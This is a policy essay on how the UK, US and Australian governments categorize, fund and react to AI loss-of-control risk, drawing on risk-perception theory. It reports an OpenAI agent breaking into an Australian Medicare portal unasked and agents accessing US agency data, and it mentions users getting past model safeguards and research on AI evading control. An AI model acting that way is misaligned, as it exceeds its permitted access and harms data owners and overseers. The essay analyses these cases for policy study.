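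Australian researchers used a much lower threshold of harm. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how they asked 64 experts to assess AI threats using the British method. The experts gave a 10–20% chance that loss of control would cause more than nine deaths, or more than $20 million in economic cost, within five years, which would be a likelihood score of 4.

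The researchers concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, but the two likelihoods refer to very different events. The British figure is the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, whereas ten deaths would fall in the second-lowest band for fatalities. The Australian figures were also judgements by people who work on AI and its governance, with no record of past cases to check them against.

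Even so, the exercise weakens the claim that AI is unsuited to scoring. British officials already score terrorist attacks largely by judgement. They also scored the new risk of a digital outage, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that their estimates run from 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. If planners find a range that wide useful, they could find one for AI useful too.

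CLTR complained in 2023 that the register's list of acute risks left out AI, even though the government had acknowledged that AI risks were both acute and chronic. It wanted the register to name a department or team responsible for each risk, and to consider how vulnerable the country was as well as how likely the event was. It also asked that assessments of chronic risks include extreme outcomes and look 15 to 25 years ahead. The AI entry published two years later discusses the longer term, but not extreme outcomes such as human extinction.

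CLTR returned to the subject in September 2025. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the think tank's finding that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. CLTR proposed a system modelled on Britain's plans for biological threats. Companies would have to report serious incidents and take part in rehearsals, and in a crisis ministers could order them to act or restrict access to a model.

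These proposals show that planning for shared consequences is weakest when the cause is still active. If an AI system attacked the power grid, generators would keep a hospital running, but engineers might be unable to restore the grid until the attack stopped. Someone would have to find out where the system was running and have the authority to shut it down, which a plan for storms doesn't cover. The register already provides extra scenarios for a risk when they would "require significantly different planning", so there is a good case for adding a sudden loss of control.

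In February 2026 an MP asked DSIT how preparations for a loss of control over AI were coordinated across government. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March by describing research. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was studying whether AI could evade human control and whether it tended to misbehave. The institute's Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals. Narayan did not mention an emergency plan, an exercise or a power to shut a system down. Some of these may exist in secret, but a minister answering the same question about floods could have named all the main arrangements.

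### Whether the money follows the category

If the acute label attracts money, AI should have less funding than comparable risks labelled acute. The AI Security Institute has grown quickly but is still small. DSIT reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. It grew out of a taskforce that began with £100 million in 2023.

The government promised more in an October 2026 package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way both to expand British AI firms and to protect the country from threats. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) lists £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. A minister had told the House of Lords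 in June that the fund was worth £500 million.

Spending on the established acute risks is much larger. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £4.2 billion over three years for flood defences in England, and the government said in 2023 that it spent about £1.5 billion a year on biological security.

| Subject | Category | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Chronic | An extra £120 million |
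| Biological security | Mainly acute, with some chronic risks | About £1.5 billion a year in 2023, and an extra £165 million in 2026 |
| Flood defences in England | Acute | £4.2 billion over three years |
| Sovereign AI Fund | An investment, not a risk | £500 million, and an extra £60 million |

The staffing gap is just as wide. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England among other things, employs more than 10,000 people.

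These differences can't show that the category caused the spending. Flood walls and pumping stations are expensive, while testing a model takes a few researchers and some computing power. Floods also damage homes most years, and 6.3 million properties in England are at risk. The government would surely spend more on floods than on testing AI even if it had never published a register. It also spends billions on climate change, which is labelled chronic, so that label doesn't keep budgets small.

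The timing doesn't fit either, because ministers announced the £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, four months before the register described AI as a chronic risk. AI has kept that label ever since, while the institute's money and staff have grown. Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's government is moving the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and that the minister for AI now attends cabinet. An unchanged label can't explain an increase in money or attention. Both might have grown more under an acute label, but nobody can observe that.

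Other causes are easier to find. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the October money to growing concern after security incidents during tests of AI models. The package also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats, so some of the new biosecurity money is for responding to AI or using it. Dividing such spending between acute and chronic budgets would be fairly arbitrary.

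A better test would follow risks that changed category. In 2012 the government added severe space weather, in which eruptions on the sun disrupt power grids and satellites, to the public register. The following year it gave the Met Office £4.6 million over three years to forecast space weather around the clock. The order of events suggests that the listing helped, but scientists had been pressing the case for years and the sun was approaching a peak in activity, so the same worry could have led to both the listing and the funding.

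Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the risks added in July 2026 with similar ones that kept their category. Suppose, with invented figures, that annual spending on protecting data centres rose from £10 million to £25 million after the listing, while spending on comparable systems rose from £10 million to £18 million. The listing could then explain the extra £7 million. That estimate would probably still be too high, because officials tend to add the risks that already worry them most.

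The category may have more influence on what the money buys. Governments prepare for acute risks with contingency plans, stockpiles and exercises. Public spending on AI risk has gone mostly to research and to testing models before release, which suits a danger that officials expect to develop over years. But officials might have made the same choices if they had classed AI as an acute risk, since nobody has much experience of planning for an AI emergency.

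The institute can test a model and warn the company, but it is not a regulator, and its access depends on agreements with developers. More money would let it test more models but would not give it the power to stop one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

### The American list of catastrophes

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 groups risks by how much harm they could do. It covers events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide, and RAND's assessment under the Act included AI alongside hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. Britain divides risks between two lists, with AI on the same list as fraud and plant pests, and pandemics on the other.

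The American grouping makes it harder to leave out the worst outcomes, because the act covers human extinction as well as lesser catastrophes. But it also combines risks that have very different kinds of evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date old eruptions, so RAND could draw on long records for both. RAND had no similar record for AI, whose danger depends on what people build and how they use it.

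The act also requires federal officials to write a strategy for protecting civilians in a global catastrophe and then test it in an exercise. The British government requires such work for acute risks, which do not include AI, so AI falls into a category that requires emergency planning in the United States but not in Britain.

Budgets within the American group are still very uneven. In 2024, the year of RAND's report, NASA had roughly $200 million for finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other agencies also paid for AI safety research, so the $10 million understates total American spending, but sharing a category had clearly not given the two hazards similar budgets.

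NASA's asteroid programme is much older than the act. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, and much of the programme's later funding has gone towards a space telescope designed for that search. NASA could tell Congress how many asteroids it had found, roughly how many were left and what the telescope would cost, but no agency in 2024 could have described the remaining work on AI that precisely.

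## Whether dramatic events move AI from one category to another

The British government promised more money for AI safety in October 2026, after several models had broken into real computer systems during tests. AI's label in the national risk register had not changed, so events may influence officials more than official lists do. A dramatic event could also change how officials categorize AI. A minister who had thought of it as the new electricity might start to think of it as a weapon or a runaway machine.

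### Why some dangers get attention

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. In one experiment, they had people listen to a list of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. They then asked whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

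Fear also depends on the kind of danger. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards. People thought a hazard was riskier the more they dreaded it, meaning the more uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly it seemed. Unfamiliarity mattered most after an accident, because people took even a small failure of a new technology as a sign of worse to come. Nuclear power scored high on dread and unfamiliarity. In one survey, students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, who gave more weight to the number of deaths, ranked it 20th.

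Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that warnings can also spread without new evidence. People repeat a warning because they assume others who repeat it know something, or because they don't want to look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable. One of the paper's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. Residents' fears were national news in 1978, and two years later Congress passed an expensive law to clean up waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein think the evidence of harm to residents never justified the alarm.

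In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is rare and sudden, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution legislation for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. It passed a law the following year, so the spill helped people who had already proposed a bill.

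Public attention then tends to fade. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed, expects a quick solution, and then loses interest after learning how much money and sacrifice the solution would take. Agencies founded during the alarm usually outlast it, and the issue can return later.

All five ideas have implications for a harm nobody has experienced, such as permanently losing control of a powerful AI system.

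| Idea | What it implies about a harm that has never happened |
|---|---|
| Availability | People underrate it unless a film or a similar event gives them an example |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | People may fear it greatly if they picture it as catastrophic and uncontrollable |
| Availability cascades | Repeated warnings can take the place of an example, whether or not they are justified |
| Focusing events | A near miss can put it on the agenda, especially if someone has a policy ready |
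| Issue-attention cycle | Interest fades when people see the cost of prevention, since nobody is suffering yet |

Some policymakers think governments need a disaster before they act. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups. Several described governance as reactive. In late 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser said that the United States had rethought its security only after the attacks of September 11, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this view is, but we can partly test whether it is right by looking at AI, where officials have reacted to a series of events since 2022 without a catastrophe.

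### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the UK government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. It set principles for the uses of AI rather than for the technology, much as a government might treat electricity. The House of Lords Library quotes the paper's aim to "avoid stifling innovation or missing opportunities". That November the same government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute to test models.

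No AI disaster had happened in those eight months. ChatGPT had shown that it could write fluently and make things up, so availability alone would have led officials to worry about misinformation or cheating in schools. They turned their attention to loss of control after prominent researchers and company heads warned of extinction, and politicians repeated the warning. Kuran and Sunstein's theory fits this well. But ministers may simply have listened to the people who knew most about the technology, and the warning could be right even if it spread by repetition.

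The public took little part. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low during both the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. If this was a cascade, it mostly involved experts, journalists and officials. It also changed what ministers said and what the government researched more than what it required of companies, since Sunak's government kept the white paper's approach and passed no general AI law.

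### DeepSeek, Paris and the turn to security

The Trump administration had already decided that AI was a race when Andreessen compared DeepSeek to Sputnik. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed an order to strengthen American "dominance" in AI on 23 January. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day he took office, but investors panicked only a week later, when the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

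Australia responded to DeepSeek by banning it from government devices on security grounds. Australian policymakers therefore seem to have seen the model as a possible source of leaks, while those in Washington saw it as a competitor.

At the next big AI summit, in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement, which, according to the House of Lords Library, focused mainly on inclusivity and sustainability. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications".

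No incident explains this turn. Voters had replaced both governments since Bletchley, which is good evidence that elections move AI from one category to another. The British case is less simple, because Labour had promised stricter rules than the previous government. Its 2024 manifesto offered binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then put off the AI bill, and in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act". The change of governing party can't explain why Labour dropped its own plan, and competition for AI investment is a likelier reason.

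The new name also changed less than it seemed to, because the institute kept one team working on controlling AI systems and another on alignment. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his organisation had to think about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", but added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". Films have made the idea of losing control of AI familiar, but a security chief who discusses the risk has to distance himself from them to be taken seriously.

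Calling the subject "security" may have helped make it respectable. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The company let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. The Trump administration had until then mostly left AI companies alone, arguing that government should not slow them down in the race with China. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls this a fundamental shift and notes that Trump had only recently backed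 away from an earlier proposal.

ChinaTechNews reports in *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) that concerns about Mythos triggered the order. The order's contents support that explanation because they match what the model could do. Trump told the Treasury and several security agencies to help set up a clearing house, through which technology companies, power companies and hospitals will find and fix software flaws. The order also calls for protection against what Cameron describes as "rogue AI actors", but the practical arrangements mostly concern hacking.

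The idea of a race shaped the response too. Later in June, after a report that users had got past the safeguards on the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to both models. Americans could misuse the models in the same way, so an order aimed at foreigners makes most sense for a technology that a government wants to keep from its rivals. In practice, Anthropic had to take both models offline for all users, and they stayed offline for more than two weeks.

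By September the White House was using a stronger term, "super intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government's testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

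The strongest warnings about loss of control are about superintelligence, but the name is only weak evidence that Washington had accepted them. The name also promises innovation, and testing remains voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not published the testing framework it finished in August, so outsiders could not check whether it covered loss of control as well as hacking.

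Cyber agencies have understandably treated such models as a hacking problem. In December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

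Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breached data had been behind a fence that was not particularly high, and that the agent had climbed over it. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said, according to ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, later called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". At the same press conference, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

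Burke compared an AI system to a gun, which implies that the owner is responsible for what the system does. Marles came closer to describing loss of control, because he worried less about the data than about a system doing something nobody had told it to do.

Officials initially classed the breach as a cyber incident. In its September *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet attributed the "cyber incident" to "mis-aligned activity" by a model. The department worked with the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the agency responsible for Medicare. The word "misaligned" came from AI research, and OpenAI had announced a framework for disclosing "misalignment" the week before Albanese revealed the breach. The company therefore helped supply the language the government used to describe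 it.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the breach mattered less for its "immediate cyber impacts" than for what it revealed about Australia's readiness for more capable AI. The government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, and they did not suit this kind of incident. The reviewers also expect AI to change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyber incidents, and want the agencies responsible for those hazards to revise their plans.

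Australia's cyber agency has warned about both misaligned AI and foreign governments that use AI to hack. Its alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* brought a term from AI control research into cyber warnings. But in October the agency called AI an "unprecedented" threat because foreign governments were using it to hack, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026). Cyber agencies have long experience of hostile states and almost none of software that breaks in without instructions, so they may find it easier to go back to warning about states.

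The proposed remedy resembles product regulation more than cyber defence or a plan for loss of control. On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from the review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly with a new offence for developers who don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

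The breach doesn't quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the public and the government did not learn about it at the same time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, which announced the breach publicly on 24 September. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Unlike an oil spill, which people can see from the shore, an AI incident may be known only to the company responsible, which can then influence when the public finds out.

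### Whether events or politics chose the category

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the political agenda, argued that advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. On that view, elections, lobbying and economic competition determine what governments want, and a dramatic event only gives them an occasion to announce it.

Australia offers some support for this. In December 2025 the government set aside earlier proposals for mandatory AI guardrails and decided to rely mostly on existing laws. But The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that ministers were already stepping up their calls for tighter regulation before the Medicare breach, and AI laws were due to start in 2027. Information Age says the incident gave the government "more fuel". The breach probably did influence what went into the plan, since a duty to report incidents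 quickly and an offence of failing to prevent harm both address what went wrong.

The United States had a similar incident. The news site Nextgov, which published Robles's report, also reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Yet the White House promoted a voluntary accord with the industry in the same month that Albanese raised possible legislation and criminal charges.

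If incidents alone determined how governments categorize AI, the Australian and American governments should have reacted more alike. Australia has no leading AI developer to hold back, whereas the American government wants its developers to beat China's. The comparison is imperfect, because the American intrusions may have been less serious and Albanese was also angry about how long OpenAI had taken to tell him. It is still the best evidence here that a government's existing interests affect what it learns from an event.

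Changes of government explain only some of these shifts. The United States and Britain had new leaders by the time of the Paris summit's turn away from safety, but Sunak led Britain before and after its move towards safety in 2023, and Albanese led Australia throughout the period. Trump signed both the order on American dominance in January 2025 and the order on testing models in June 2026. The second order departed from his earlier policy, and Mythos is the most obvious reason, since the order dealt with that model's particular ability.

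Lobbying is harder to assess because much of it happens in private. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public considers unimportant. AI was such an issue in June 2025, when their survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Lobbyists may therefore have more influence between dramatic events than just after one has caught the public's attention.

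Downs's cycle describes the first half of the story reasonably well. Alarm rose in 2023, and by early 2025 governments were talking about how much safety might reduce their growth and competitiveness. The British institute outlasted the alarm, as Downs would expect. Official concern did not end with the Paris summit. It returned in 2026, when it became clear what models could do to computer systems.

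### Which dangers mobilise the public

Public pressure could limit what lobbyists achieve. In November 2025, a year before the US midterm elections, Trippenbach and colleagues noted that several campaign groups had formed to help elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. Trippenbach and colleagues expected American policy to favour the industry unless many people demanded otherwise.

In a test of messages about AI on 1,063 respondents, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

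That seems to contradict Slovic, since few things should inspire more dread than human extinction, but people can fear a danger without acting on it. In several polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet this concern did not produce a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, but its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

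A single death affected online searches more than warnings of extinction did. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, blamed his conversations with ChatGPT. The availability heuristic would predict this, because any parent can imagine losing a child.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should build on such everyday concerns. If people demand action on jobs and children, politicians will pay more attention to AI in general, and that should create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks. But their message test measured only how people responded, so it can't show that a politician who promises to protect children from chatbots will later regulate superintelligence.

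The 1962 rule that drug companies must prove their products work is an encouraging precedent. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, and his bill was struggling in Congress when Americans learned in July 1962 how narrowly they had avoided thalidomide. Congress passed it within three months. Public fear of one terrible side effect had helped to pass a much wider rule, though requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative.

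California's experience with AI is less encouraging for this strategy. In the autumn of 2025 the state passed a law requiring makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and another requiring large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The chatbot law doesn't address loss of control, and the frontier law had its own sponsor and supporters. Concern about children may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI companies, but someone still had to write the frontier bill, as Kefauver had written his before anyone in Congress was worried about thalidomide.
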